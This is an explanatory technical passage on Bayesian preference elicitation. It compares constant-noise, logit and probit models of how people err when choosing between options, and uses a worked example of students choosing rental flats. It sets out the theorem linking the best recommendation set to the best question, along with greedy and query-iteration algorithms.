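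Pallone and colleagues include random picks partly to account for moments of indecision, especially when a person has no strong opinion about the options. But their model gives strong and weak opinions the same error rate, so this example fits the objection better than the model.

A defender of the constant-noise model can reply that choices can be hard for reasons other than a small utility gap. Gajos and Weld warn that people may struggle to compare two very different designs because the comparison involves so many trade-offs. A student may find it easier to choose between two similar flats at slightly different rents than between a studio on campus and a house by the sea, even if the utility gap is larger in the second case. This is a good argument against assuming that the gap alone determines the error rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is constant.

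The defender can also say that errors about near-ties do little harm. After a click on x4, the model makes w = 0.50 nine times less likely than w = 0.52, far too strong a conclusion if both students were choosing almost at random. But x2 is the best of the five flats for both students, so confusing them does not affect the final recommendation.

That reply is less convincing for the promised speed of learning. As the system narrows down w, a pair that still divides the belief equally must have utility lines that cross inside the remaining range. The student is then close to indifferent between the two flats, so good questioning produces more and more near-ties. If people err more on near-ties, the error rate will rise towards 50% with further questions, and each pick will reduce the entropy by less and less instead of by a constant amount. Experiments would have to test whether people's errors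 follow this pattern, but a designer who expects them to needs a response model in which the error rate depends on the utility gap.

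## The logit model: people err less as the options differ more

In the logit model, the chance of a mistake depends on how much utility the person would lose by making it. The probability that a person with weights w picks x from a set S is

P(x | w, S) = exp(γ·u(x; w)) / Σ exp(γ·u(y; w)), where the sum runs over every option y in S, including x

The sharpness γ is a positive number that determines how closely the picks follow the utilities. With two options, only the utility gap matters:

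P(x | w, {x, y}) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ·[u(x; w) − u(y; w)]))

If the gap is zero, the person picks each option half the time. At a gap of 1/γ they pick the worse one 27% of the time, at 3/γ about 5%, and at 5/γ less than 1%. Viappiani and Boutilier try two values of γ on the five flats, whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 10, a student picks the worse flat 27% of the time at a gap of 0.1. With γ = 1, the error rate is still 27% at a gap of 1, the full length of the scale.

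The table gives the probability that different students pick x4, the largest and most remote flat, over x1, the smallish one closer to campus:

| Student's w | Utility gap in favour of x4 | Constant noise, β = 0.1 | Logit, γ = 10 | Logit, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.414 | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| 0.50 | −0.015 | 10% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.52 | 0.012 | 90% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.251 | 90% | 92% | 56% |
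| 1.00 | 0.650 | 90% | 99.8% | 66% |

The logit model predicts nearly the same behavior for students with w = 0.50 and w = 0.52, whereas the constant-noise model places them at opposite extremes.

Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* works out what happens at the extreme values of γ. As γ grows without limit, the logit model becomes the noiseless model, in which the person always picks the best option and splits ties evenly. As γ falls to zero, they pick every option equally often, so their choices give no information about their utility function.

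Mistakes in this model also tend to lose the person little utility, because mistakes that would lose a lot are rare. Viappiani and Boutilier compare three choices at γ = 3. Between options worth 1 and 0, the person errs 5% of the time and loses 0.047 on average. Between options worth 1 and 0.99, they err almost half the time but lose only 0.005 on average. The average loss is largest, at 0.089, between options worth 0.66 and 0.33. For two options, the average loss can never exceed 0.279/γ, however far apart their utilities are. Under constant noise, the average loss grows in proportion to the gap, with no upper limit.

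### Deriving the formula from random utility

The formula may look arbitrary, but it follows from a simple account of how people choose. Suppose that each time a person looks at an option, they perceive its utility plus some random noise:

U(x) = u(x; w) + ε(x)

They pick the option with the largest total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is exactly the logit model. The Gumbel distribution gives the probability that the noise is at most z as

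P(ε ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−γz))

Its standard deviation is about 1.28/γ, so a higher sharpness means less noise.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, work through the case of two options. Let d be the utility gap u(x; w) − u(y; w), and suppose that the noise on x happens to be z. The person picks x if the noise on y is at most z + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−γ(z + d))). To get the overall probability, average this over all values of z, using the Gumbel density γ·exp(−γz)·exp(−exp(−γz)). The substitution t = exp(−γz) turns the average into an easy integral:

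∫₀^∞ exp(−t·[1 + exp(−γd)]) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−γd))

Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, extends this to sets of any size with a convenient property of the Gumbel distribution. The largest of several noisy utilities is itself a fixed utility plus Gumbel noise of the same spread, so all the rivals of x behave like one option with utility

(1/γ)·ln Σ exp(γ·u(y; w)), where the sum leaves out x

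Take a student with w = 0.5 and γ = 10 who sees x1, x2 and x4. The utilities of x1 and x2 are 0.515 and 0.550, and together they compete with x4 like a single flat with utility 0.603. This exceeds either utility alone because each flat has its own noise, which gives two chances for a high value. The student picks x4 26% of the time, x1 30% and x2 43%.

The statisticians Bradley and Terry used the two-option version of the logit formula in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959 the psychologist Luce derived the general version from an axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options do not depend on the rest of the set. Gumbel noise implies choice probabilities of the logit form, and the economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974, according to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009). A designer who adopts the formula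 for convenience therefore also assumes that the noise is Gumbel.

The obvious alternative is normally distributed noise, which gives the probit model. For pairs, the two models predict similar error rates unless the utility gap is large, in which case the logit model predicts more errors. At a gap of 5/γ, it predicts errors 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a probit model with the same noise variance. For three or more options, probit probabilities are integrals with no simple formula, so a program has to approximate them.

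### One click on the largest flat

Suppose again that the student sees x1 and x4 and picks x4. With a uniform prior, the new belief has the same shape as the choice probability:

P(w | pick of x4) ∝ 1 / (1 + exp(−γ·[1.33w − 0.68]))

With γ = 10, the average of w rises from 0.5 to 0.737, compared with 0.704 under the constant-noise model and 0.756 under the noiseless model. The system recommends x4 under all three models.

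The probability that the student really prefers x4 is 89% with γ = 10, almost the same as under constant noise with β = 0.1. Constant noise spreads the remaining probability evenly over every w below 0.511, leaving a 6% chance that w is below 0.3. But the logit model concentrates it just below 0.511, where the student could easily make a mistake, and leaves less than a 1% chance that w is below 0.3.

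Unlike in the other two models, the click also changes the relative probabilities of weights on the same side of the boundary. It makes w = 1 almost twice as likely as w = 0.52, because a student with w = 1 would nearly always make this pick, while one with w = 0.52 would make it only slightly more than half the time.

With γ = 1, the click raises the average of w only to 0.555, and the best recommendation is still x2, as it was before the student clicked on anything.

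### Showing the same pair four times

The three response models differ most clearly when a person contradicts themselves. Suppose the website shows the student x1 and x4 four times, and the student picks x4 three times and x1 once.

Under the noiseless model, no range of w survives, because the picks contradict each other.

If w is above 0.511, one of the four picks was a mistake, and if w is below 0.511, three were. Under constant noise with β = 0.1, the likelihoods are 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009, a ratio of 81 to 1. The likelihood is the same for every w from 0.511 to 1.

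Under the logit model, the likelihood is highest where the student would pick x4 three times out of four. The odds of picking x4 over x1 are exp(γ × gap), so odds of 3 to 1 mean that

gap = ln 3 / γ ≈ 1.10 / γ

With γ = 10 the gap is 0.110. Since the gap is also 1.33w − 0.68, the most likely value of w is 0.594. Under this model, the single pick of x1 is evidence that the student likes x4 only a little better.

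With γ = 1, the gap would have to be 1.10, but the largest possible gap in favour of x4 is 0.65, so the likelihood rises all the way to w = 1. A student whose choices are this noisy must like x4 very much to pick it three times out of four.

| Response model | Most likely w | Average w | Chance that the student prefers x4 to x1 | Best single recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | none | none | none | none |
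| Constant noise, β = 0.1 | anything above 0.511 | 0.749 | 99% | x4 |
| Logit, γ = 10 | 0.594 | 0.622 | 87% | x2 |
| Logit, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.603 | 65% | x2 |

After the same four clicks, the constant-noise program recommends x4, while both logit programs recommend x2, a flat the student has not yet seen. With γ = 1, the most likely w is 1, where x4 would be best, but the belief is so spread out that the average w is only 0.603. A program that used only the most likely w would therefore recommend x4, even though x2 has higher expected utility under the same model.

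### Strength of preference from mistakes

In the logit model, mistakes are evidence of how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The constant-noise model could not distinguish a student who picked x4 on 60 of 100 showings from one who picked it on all 20. In the logit model with γ = 10, the estimate of w is about 0.542 for the first student, with a standard error of 0.015, and the most likely w for the second is 1.

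The model can measure a strong preference only roughly, because people with strong preferences make few mistakes. A student with w = 0.9 would pick x4 in 99.4% of showings and one with w = 1 in 99.8%, so even a hundred showings would barely distinguish them. The pair is most useful for students who are nearly indifferent between the two flats.

The website can learn the strength of a student's preference from occasional mistakes on many different pairs, just as well as from repeating one question. This works because, under linear utility, the utility difference in every pair depends on the same w. A student is unlikely to answer the same question a hundred times, and if they remembered their earlier answer they would probably just repeat it, which would make their preference look stronger than it is.

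The noise also limits how precisely a system can learn. Ten error-free picks can narrow w to less than a thousandth of its original range. With γ = 10 and pairs that differ as much as x1 and x4, ten picks near the point of indifference leave a standard error of about 0.05. Reducing it to 0.001 would take more than 20,000 picks, because quadrupling the number of picks only halves the error. One would expect this slowdown if good questioning leads to more and more near-ties.

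All of these inferences depend on the assumption that the utility gap alone determines the error rate. If a student wavers between two flats because the flats are hard to compare or the student is tired, the logit model will wrongly imply that the student's preference is weak.

### Sharpness and the scale of utility

For the four showings, the most likely w is 1 with γ = 1, 0.594 with γ = 10 and 0.520 with γ = 100. We cannot tell from the picks alone which estimate is right, because they determine only the product of γ and the utility gap. That product is 1.10 whenever the required gap is possible.

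This problem arises for any utilities because the formula contains γ and the utilities only as a product. Doubling every utility and halving γ therefore leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Bierlaire makes the same point about linear utility, where the data determine the product of γ and each weight, but not γ or the weight alone.

For example, suppose a student's picks are best explained when sharpness times weight is 6 for size and 4 for closeness. The student could have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a sharpness of 10, or weights of 1.2 and 0.8 and a sharpness of 5. In the second case, they care twice as much about both but are twice as noisy. Either way, the trade-off between size and closeness is 6 to 4, which is all the website needs to rank flats for this student. Comparing students, say to give the last large flat to whoever wants it most, would take more information, because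 a student who cares a lot but clicks carelessly can look exactly like one who cares little and clicks attentively.

The usual remedy is to fix either γ or the scale of the weights by convention. Bierlaire notes that analysts commonly set γ to 1 and let the weights take any size. The five-flat example instead makes the weights add up to one, so γ has a definite meaning and the designer has to choose or estimate it. Also setting γ to 1 would assume that this student picks almost at random.

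### The case for the logit model

The logit model's choice probabilities change gradually with w, so the belief has no sudden jump at 0.511, the point of indifference, and a small change in the student's preferences has only a small effect on what the system concludes. Like constant noise, the logit model never rules out any w, so it can recover from a mistake.

It is also easy to fit. The logarithm of the likelihood for one pick of x is

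γ·u(x; w) − ln Σ exp(γ·u(y; w))

If utility is linear and γ is fixed, the first term is linear in w and the second curves downwards, so the whole expression is concave, and so is its sum over many picks. An uphill search will therefore reach the highest point instead of stopping at a lower peak. The constant-noise likelihood consists of flat steps separated by sudden drops, so the same search has no slope to follow from one step to a higher one.

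The logit model's smoothness also helps in choosing questions. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, searched for informative sets in catalogues with millions of items, where checking every set is impossible. Their program starts with hypothetical items whose attributes can take any value, adjusts those attributes step by step to make the question more valuable, and then replaces the items with the nearest real ones. Each step depends on how a small change in an item changes the probability of each answer, which can be calculated from the logit formula. Under the noiseless model, most small changes have no effect on the answer.

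The model has a long record outside preference elicitation. McFadden's best-known test of it involved the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) around San Francisco. According to his account in the transport magazine ACCESS (2002), a research team surveyed commuters before the railway opened, used their existing choices to forecast how they would travel afterwards, and then interviewed the same people again. The team forecast that 6.3% would take BART to work, and 6.2% did. Its forecasts were less accurate for driving alone (55.8%, against an actual 59.9%), buses (14.9% against 12.2%) and carpools (22.9% against 21.7%).

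The official forecast for the railway had been about 15% of work trips. McFadden shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2000 for methods of analysing such choices, according to Northwestern University's *Daniel McFadden Delivers Moses Lecture*.

The forecast is impressive, though the near-perfect figure for BART was partly luck, since the forecast for driving alone was off by four points. It is weaker evidence about how people err, because the noise in travel forecasting stands for everything the researcher does not know about each commuter, such as a bad knee or a free parking space. A commuter who takes a slower route for one of these reasons has not made a mistake. A recommender that uses the same formula for one person treats the noise as error, but the commuting data do not show whether people's errors shrink as the utility gap grows.

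The strongest objection to the logit model is that it can overreact to mistakes that have nothing to do with utility. With β = 0.1, one click between two flats changes the odds by at most a factor of nine under the constant-noise model, but the logit model has no such limit. If a student with w = 0 accidentally taps x4, the click multiplies the odds of w = 1 against w = 0 by about 900 at γ = 10. The model can recover because it has not ruled out any value of w, but it may need several more picks. Lowering γ reduces the effect of accidental clicks, but the model then learns less from every deliberate choice.

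### Choices between gambles

So far the utility function has had a known form with unknown weights, and each option has had known attributes. Chen and Liu don't assume a known form, and their options are lotteries over sums of money, such as a 35% chance of $32,800 and otherwise nothing. The person values each lottery by its expected utility (the average utility of its possible payoffs) plus Gumbel noise. The choice between two lotteries then follows the logit formula, with expected utilities in place of u(x; w) and noise scale σ = 1/γ.

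Their method requires only that the utility curve for money rises, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that the slope stays below some limit. It does not assume a formula for the curve. Setting the utility of receiving nothing to 0 and that of the largest payoff to 1 fixes the scale, so the method can estimate σ together with the curve.

The likelihood depends only on the curve's height at payoffs that appear in some lottery, so the search doesn't have to cover every possible curve. Chen and Liu prove that straight lines between those points fit the data as well as any other permitted curve. They then divide all the heights by σ, which makes the search a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. They say that normal noise would generally make the problem non-convex. But it can remain convex for pairs with independent noise, because the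 logarithm of the probit probability is also concave. The difficulties arise with larger sets or correlated errors.

They also prove that with N different payoffs and K comparisons, the error in the scaled heights shrinks in proportion to √(N/K), provided that the comparisons are varied enough to determine every height. If some comparisons only repeat information from others, the error may never reach zero. Learning the whole curve also requires closely spaced payoffs, so a finer curve needs more payoffs, and the number of comparisons must grow faster than the number of payoffs.

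Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated person. The estimates improved with more comparisons, and faster when they built in the fact that the utility curve rises and flattens out. When they fixed σ at 1 or 100 instead of the true value of 10, the errors hardly shrank with more data. This was guaranteed, because they measured errors in utility divided by σ, and fixing σ at the wrong value puts the top of that scaled curve at the wrong height.

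The simulated person was also very noisy. With σ = 10 and utilities between 0 and 1, this person would choose $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Chen and Liu cite evidence that real people's risky choices are about 75–85% consistent when the question is repeated, whereas the simulated person would give the same answer twice only about half the time. After 1,000 varied comparisons involving 200 payoffs, the largest error in the scaled curve averaged 0.154, although the true curve rises only from 0 to 0.1. The simulation confirms that the errors fall, but at this level of noise even 1,000 answers did not give a usable curve. People as consistent as those in the cited research should be much easier to learn from.

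## Does the response model change which set should be shown?

A student looking for a flat on a website may take one of the first they see, or stay for ten more sets. If they are about to leave, the website should show flats they will probably like. Otherwise, it could show flats that reveal more about their preferences, even if none are attractive. A designer might therefore expect to need a rule for when to switch from asking questions to making recommendations.

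Viappiani and Boutilier proved that this conflict disappears under the noiseless model, at least for a system that looks only one question ahead. It also disappears under constant noise, with the result worded slightly differently. Under the logit model, the conflict can return if the person's choices are noisy enough.

### Two values for the same set

The expected utility of selection (EUS) measures how good a set is as advice. It is the average utility of the option the person will pick:

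EUS(S) = Σ P(pick x) × EU(x | pick x), where the sum runs over every x in S

Here P(pick x) is the probability of the pick under the current belief, and EU(x | pick x) is the expected utility of x after the system has updated its belief on that pick. Under the noiseless model, EUS is simply the average utility of the person's favourite in the set:

EUS(S) = ∫ max over x in S of u(x; w) P(w) dw

The expected posterior utility (EPU) measures how good the set is as a question. The system sees the pick, updates its belief, and then recommends the best option in the whole catalogue:

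EPU(S) = Σ P(pick x) × max over y of EU(y | pick x)

The expected value of information of a set S is EPU(S) − max over y of EU(y), the improvement over recommending something without asking. The second term is the same for every set, so the set with the highest EPU also has the highest value of information.

A set can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the five-flat example, consider x3, the flat with the worst expected utility, and x5, which is never the student's favourite. If the student never errs, their pick from this pair has an average utility of only 0.507, less than the 0.550 they would get from x2 without being asked anything. But the pair works extremely well as a question. The two flats are equally good at w = 0.474, so the pick shows which side of this value the student's w is on, and the website can recommend x1 after a pick of x3 and x4 after a pick of x5. The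 average utility after this recommendation is 0.673, within 0.001 of the best that any pair can achieve.

Unlike the fall in entropy that Pallone and colleagues maximise, EPU gives no credit for learning about w unless it changes the recommendation.

### Why the individually best options can make a poor set

Filling a page with the k options that have the highest expected utility can go wrong, as Viappiani and Boutilier show using the laptop example, which comes from Price and Messinger. The seller now has four laptops, and the video editors (who want speed) and travelling executives (who want battery life) are equally common.

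| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

The two best individual laptops are B and C. If the seller shows both and customers never err, an editor takes B and an executive takes C, and each gets a utility of 0.6. If the seller shows A and D instead, the editor takes A, the executive takes D, and each gets 1. The best pair therefore contains neither of the best individual laptops. B and C are both compromises, so a customer who can choose gains little from seeing both.

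All six pairs are equally good as questions. Any pick reveals which kind of customer this is, so the seller can then recommend A or D, and the EPU is always 1. The best recommendation set is therefore also one of the best questions here, but most of the six pairs are poor recommendation sets.

If people picked at random, the EUS of a set would be the average of its options' expected utilities, so showing the k options with the highest expected utility would maximise it. A website that ranks flats by expected utility and shows the top few is therefore showing the best set for a student who picks at random.

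### Why the best recommendation set is also a best question

The proof for the noiseless model has four steps.

**1. EUS never exceeds EPU.** The option the person picks is in the catalogue, so after any pick, the best option in the catalogue has at least as much expected utility as the picked one. Averaging over the possible picks gives EUS(S) ≤ EPU(S) under every response model.

**2. Replacing each option with a recommendation.** The replacement for each option in S is the best single recommendation if the person picks that option. These replacements form a new set, T(S). For the pair x3 and x5, they are x1 and x4.

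**3. The new set is at least as good a recommendation as the old set was a question.** Suppose the website asks about x3 and x5, then recommends x1 or x4 depending on the answer. It could instead show x1 and x4 directly. Every student could still take the flat that the website would have recommended to them, and some could do better. For example, a student with w = 0.49 prefers x5 to x3, so the website would have recommended x4, but they actually prefer x1. Choosing directly between x1 and x4 lets them have it. The same argument applies to any set, so

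EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S)

In the example, the gain is tiny, from 0.673 to 0.674.

**4. Put the inequalities together.** Let S* be the set of k options with the highest EUS. For any other set S of the same size,

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*)

The first inequality is step 3, the second holds because no set has a higher EUS than S*, and the third is step 1. So no set is a better question than S*. If S is S*, the two ends of the chain are equal, so EUS(S*) = EPU(S*).

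T(S) may contain fewer than k options, because two different picks can lead to the same recommendation. The proof still holds, since adding options to a set never lowers its EUS if people always pick the best one.

For the five flats, the best pair is x1 and x4, which scores 0.674 on both measures. The best recommendation without asking a question is worth 0.550, so the pair's value of information is 0.124.

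The equality also means that once the person picks an option, that option is the best recommendation. If the student clicks on x4, the website can recommend x4. The student can stop or continue at any time, and the designer does not need separate phases for asking and recommending.

The result also removes one reason to ask about imaginary options. Step 2 replaces an invented flat with a real one without reducing the set's value, so a designer doesn't need to invent a flat with just the right attributes to make a question more revealing. This is convenient because, as Viappiani and Boutilier note, behavioural scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical items.

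### Constant noise: true for sets of at most k options

Under constant noise, the student sometimes picks the wrong flat, which lowers a set's value both as advice and as a question. For the pair x1 and x4 with β = 0.1, both values fall from 0.674 to 0.641, but the pair is still the best on both measures.

Step 3 still holds because the error rate does not depend on w. When the website asks about S and then makes a recommendation, a student gets the recommendation that follows from their true favourite with probability α, and each of the other recommendations with probability β. If the website shows T(S) directly, the student gets the best of those same recommendations with probability α and each of the others with probability β. Since α is larger than β, giving the best recommendation probability α cannot make the student worse off.

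The wording changes because T(S) may have fewer options than S. Without noise, the system could fill the gap with any option without making the set worse, but with noise the person might pick the extra option by mistake. The theorem is therefore that the best recommendation set of *at most* k options is also the best question of at most k options. Viappiani and Boutilier point out in the 2011 summary that the original wording also holds if a set may contain the same option twice.

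For the five flats, the number the website should show can depend on whether the designer fixes β or the tremble rate. With β fixed at 0.1, the best set of at most three flats is still the pair x1 and x4. Adding x2, the best third flat, lowers the EUS from 0.641 to 0.631 because the total error rate rises from 10% to 20%. If the designer instead fixes the tremble rate at 20%, adding x2 raises the EUS to 0.647.

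### Logit noise: true up to a bounded loss

Under the logit model, the replacement in step 2 can make a set worse, because it changes the utility gaps between the options and therefore the error rate. With γ = 1, the best pair of flats to ask about is x3 and x4, with an EPU of 0.570. A student who picks x3 is then recommended x1, and one who picks x4 is recommended x2. But replacing x3 and x4 with x1 and x2 gives a set with an EUS of only 0.555. For most students, x1 and x2 are closer in utility than x3 and x4, so students are more likely to pick the one they like less.

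The proof can still go through with a correction for the damage that noise does. Take two options whose utilities differ by z for some person. They pick the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(γz)) and then lose z, so their average loss is

loss(z) = z / (1 + exp(γz))

The loss is small for very small and very large gaps, so the worst gap lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 + exp(γz) = γz × exp(γz), or (γz − 1) × exp(γz) = 1

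Now write a for γz − 1. Since exp(γz) = e × exp(a), the equation becomes

a × exp(a) = 1/e

The solution has a name, the Lambert W function. L(y) is the number a for which a × exp(a) = y, so here a = L(1/e) ≈ 0.279. The worst gap is therefore z = (1 + a)/γ ≈ 1.279/γ. At that gap exp(γz) = 1/a, and substituting this into the formula for the loss gives the limit already mentioned for pairs:

greatest loss = a/γ ≈ 0.279/γ

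The person makes a mistake about 22% of the time at this gap. For k options, the worst case is one good option and k − 1 equally bad ones, and the same calculation gives

greatest loss = L((k − 1)/e) / γ

The largest loss that any value of w can produce is about 0.463/γ for three options, 0.718/γ for five and 1.10/γ for ten. The system does not know w, but since this limit holds for every w, it also holds for the average loss over the system's belief.

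With this bound, the chain of inequalities becomes

EPU(S) under logit ≤ EUS(T(S)) without noise ≤ EUS(T(S)) under logit + L((k − 1)/e)/γ

The first inequality holds because a person who picks perfectly from T(S) does at least as well as one who gets one of its options at random, whatever the probabilities. The best recommendation set under logit noise is therefore within L((k − 1)/e)/γ of the best question.

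Viappiani and Boutilier give an intuitive reason to regard this loss as small. If two options differed in utility by 0.279/γ, the bound for pairs, the person would choose the worse one 43% of the time and so could barely tell the two apart.

The bound should also be compared with what a question can gain, and this comparison is less reassuring when γ is low. With γ = 10, the bound is 0.028 for a pair of flats, while the best question improves the recommendation by 0.112, so the best recommendation set keeps at least three quarters of the possible gain. With γ = 1, the bound is 0.279 and the best question gains only 0.020, so the guarantee is not useful.

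The table gives EUS first and EPU second for four of the ten pairs, using the values that Viappiani and Boutilier calculated:

| Pair | Noiseless | Constant noise, β = 0.1 | Logit, γ = 10 | Logit, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.662 / 0.672 | 0.636 / 0.639 | 0.647 / 0.653 | 0.555 / 0.555 |
| x1, x4 | 0.674 / 0.674 | 0.641 / 0.641 | 0.662 / 0.662 | 0.544 / 0.560 |
| x3, x4 | 0.661 / 0.669 | 0.616 / 0.637 | 0.651 / 0.662 | 0.502 / 0.570 |
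| x3, x5 | 0.507 / 0.673 | 0.483 / 0.640 | 0.490 / 0.650 | 0.406 / 0.553 |

In the first three columns, x1 and x4 are the best pair to recommend, and no pair is a better question. A website should therefore start with the same set under any of these three response models. With γ = 1, the best pair to recommend is x1 and x2, but the best question is x3 and x4.

When people choose almost at random, a recommendation set should contain options that are good on average, so that a careless pick does little harm. The best set is therefore x1 and x2, the flats with the highest expected utilities. A question should contain options that differ as much as possible, because only a large gap will show through the noise. The best question is x3 and x4, because the gap between them runs from 0.75 in favour of x3 to 1 in favour of x4, a wider range than for any other pair.

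The rule that the student can take the flat they picked also fails at γ = 1, because the best recommendation after one click on x4 is x2.

### Choosing sets as if people never erred

A designer who expects logit noise could look for the set with the highest EUS under that noise. A simpler approach is to select the set as though the person would choose without error, then use the logit model only to interpret the choice.

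In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) recommend this simpler approach for preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best design by asking people to choose between examples. For instance, a person wearing a robotic exoskeleton might try two ways of walking and say which is more comfortable. The method usually starts from a Gaussian process rather than a fixed formula for the utility function. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here one in which similar options tend to have similar utilities.

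Their measure, the expected utility of the best option, is the same as EUS under the noiseless model. Astudillo and colleagues prove that, if people actually follow the logit model, the set that maximises it satisfies

EPU(chosen set) under logit ≥ highest EPU without noise − L((k − 1)/e)/γ

The permitted loss is the same as before, but it is measured against the best question the system could ask someone who never errs, which is at least as good as the best question under noise.

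In the five-flat example, ignoring the noise when choosing the set helps at γ = 1. The noiseless choice, x1 and x4, improves the recommendation by 0.010, while the best recommendation set under the true noise, x1 and x2, improves it by 0.005. Showing x3 and x4 does better than both, with an improvement of 0.020.

Astudillo and colleagues also prove that, for pairs from a finite catalogue, the expected shortfall of the recommendation shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. The proof assumes that people choose the better option with a probability at least some fixed margin above one half. Constant noise meets this condition, but the logit model meets it only if no two options can be almost equally good. The proof therefore does not cover the logit model for the five flats with a uniform prior, because some students are almost indifferent between x1 and x4, and such near-ties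 are what make the logit model attractive.

The researchers contrast their measure with expected improvement, a popular rule borrowed from problems where each option's value can be measured directly. It scores a set only on how much it is expected to beat the best option found so far, so once the system knows that option's value well, showing it again adds nothing to the score. Suppose a website knows exactly how much a student likes one flat but is unsure about two others, which may both be better or both be worse. Under expected improvement, the website can keep asking the student to compare the two uncertain flats with each other and never find out whether either beats the known one. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case in which this goes on forever.

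They compared the methods on six simulated problems, with 150 questions after a random start and moderate logit noise. Two of the problems drew on human data (preferences over 100 kinds of sushi, and 100 judgements about which of two animations looked more like fire), but a computer generated the answers during the tests. With pairs, their method gave the best results on every problem except car cabin design. It found good options in fewer questions with sets of four than with pairs, and going from four to six helped less.

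### Greedy search and query iteration

Finding the exact best set takes too long for a website. A list of 187 flats contains 17,391 pairs and more than a million sets of three. Computing EPU is even slower, because for every possible pick the program must also search the whole list for the best recommendation. Because of the equivalence theorem, the program can skip this extra search and maximise EUS instead.

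In the timings that Viappiani and Boutilier reported in 2011, exact search was much faster using EUS than EPU, but still too slow. With 187 options, it took about 30 minutes using EPU and 7 minutes using EUS. With 506 options, it took two weeks using EPU and two days using EUS.

**Greedy search** starts with the best single recommendation, then repeatedly adds whichever option raises the EUS most. For the five flats, it starts with x2 and adds x1, which gives an EUS of 0.662, compared with 0.674 for the best possible pair. In the laptop example, it starts with one of the compromises, B or C, and can reach only 0.8 out of 1 because it never replaces its first choice.

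The method has a guarantee because EUS without noise is submodular, which means that an option adds less to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. A second laptop for editors is worth less if the set already has one. Greedy search therefore achieves at least

1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the best possible value, both as a recommendation and as a question. This is 75% for pairs, and it falls towards 63% as the sets get larger. Submodularity also saves time. An option's contribution can only shrink as the set grows, so the program can skip any option whose earlier contribution was already too small to win.

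Noise weakens the guarantee. Under constant noise, EUS is still submodular, but adding an option can lower it. A randomised version of greedy search achieves at least 1/e of the best value, about 37%, on average. Under the logit model, EUS is not submodular. The program can instead run greedy search as if there were no noise, but this lowers the guaranteed share by the loss bound divided by the best noiseless EUS. For pairs of the five flats, the guaranteed share is then 71% at γ = 10 and 34% at γ = 1.

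None of these percentages is very informative for the five flats. Recommending x2 alone, without asking anything, achieves 0.550 out of 0.674, or 82%. The guarantees apply to total utility rather than the gain from showing a set, so a method could satisfy them and still choose a useless question.

**Query iteration** turns the proof of the theorem into an algorithm. It starts with any set, replaces each option with the item that would be best to recommend if the user picked that option, and repeats until the set stops improving. If it starts with x1 and x3, the first round gives x2 and x3, and the second gives x1 and x4. A round never makes the set worse without noise or with constant noise, but with logit noise it can, by at most the loss bound.

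The result depends on the starting set, and the method can get stuck. If every pick leads to the same recommendation, the set shrinks to a single option, and the system learns nothing from the user's choice. At γ = 1 this happens immediately if the website starts with x2 and x4, because x2 is the best recommendation whichever flat the student picks. Viappiani and Boutilier get good results by starting with the best single recommendation, then drawing random weights from the current belief and adding the option with the highest utility under each draw. Without noise, this start always leads to a question with some value.

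Query iteration guarantees only 1/k of the best value, or half for pairs, but it is faster than greedy search. In the 2011 timings, it took 0.15 seconds for 187 options and 0.05 seconds for 506, while greedy search took about a second.

### Testing the methods on simulated people

Viappiani and Boutilier tested both methods on the 187 rental flats and on a data set of 506 homes in Boston. The program's prior was the correct distribution of people's weights. After every pick, they measured the true regret of the program's best recommendation.

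In the tests with logit noise, greedy search chose each set as if the person never erred, but the program updated its belief using the logit model with the true γ. The researchers also tried allowing for the noise when choosing sets and found no advantage. These results support ignoring noise when choosing what to show, but not when interpreting the answer, where ignoring it could be a much more serious mistake.

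With sets of three rental flats and 20 simulated people, the number of rounds needed to find the best flat was:

| Method | γ = 20 ("low" noise) | γ = 5 ("high" noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5 | about 12 |
| Query iteration, started from sampled favourites | 8 | 10 |

More noise slowed both methods, but both still needed a reasonable number of questions. The noise was also milder than "high" may sound. Sets of these rental flats typically had an EUS between 4 and 5, so utilities went well above 1. With γ = 5, a simulated person picks the worse of two flats 27% of the time if their utilities differ by 0.2, but less than 1% of the time if they differ by 1.

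The Boston results were less reassuring. With pairs, all the deliberate strategies brought regret to zero or nearly zero within ten rounds at γ = 20. At γ = 5, greedy search usually found the best home, but in a few runs it settled on a worse one and was still recommending it when the simulation ended after 30 rounds. Query iteration did quite well in the same test. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that the theoretical guarantees of greedy search may not be enough in practice.

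They also measured how much utility logit noise actually costs. The table shows the difference between EUS with and without noise over all pairs of rental flats, along with the theoretical bound:

| γ | Average loss | Largest loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

At γ = 10 and γ = 30, the average loss across pairs is less than a third of the bound. The largest losses are close to the bound, so a much tighter bound could not hold for every pair.

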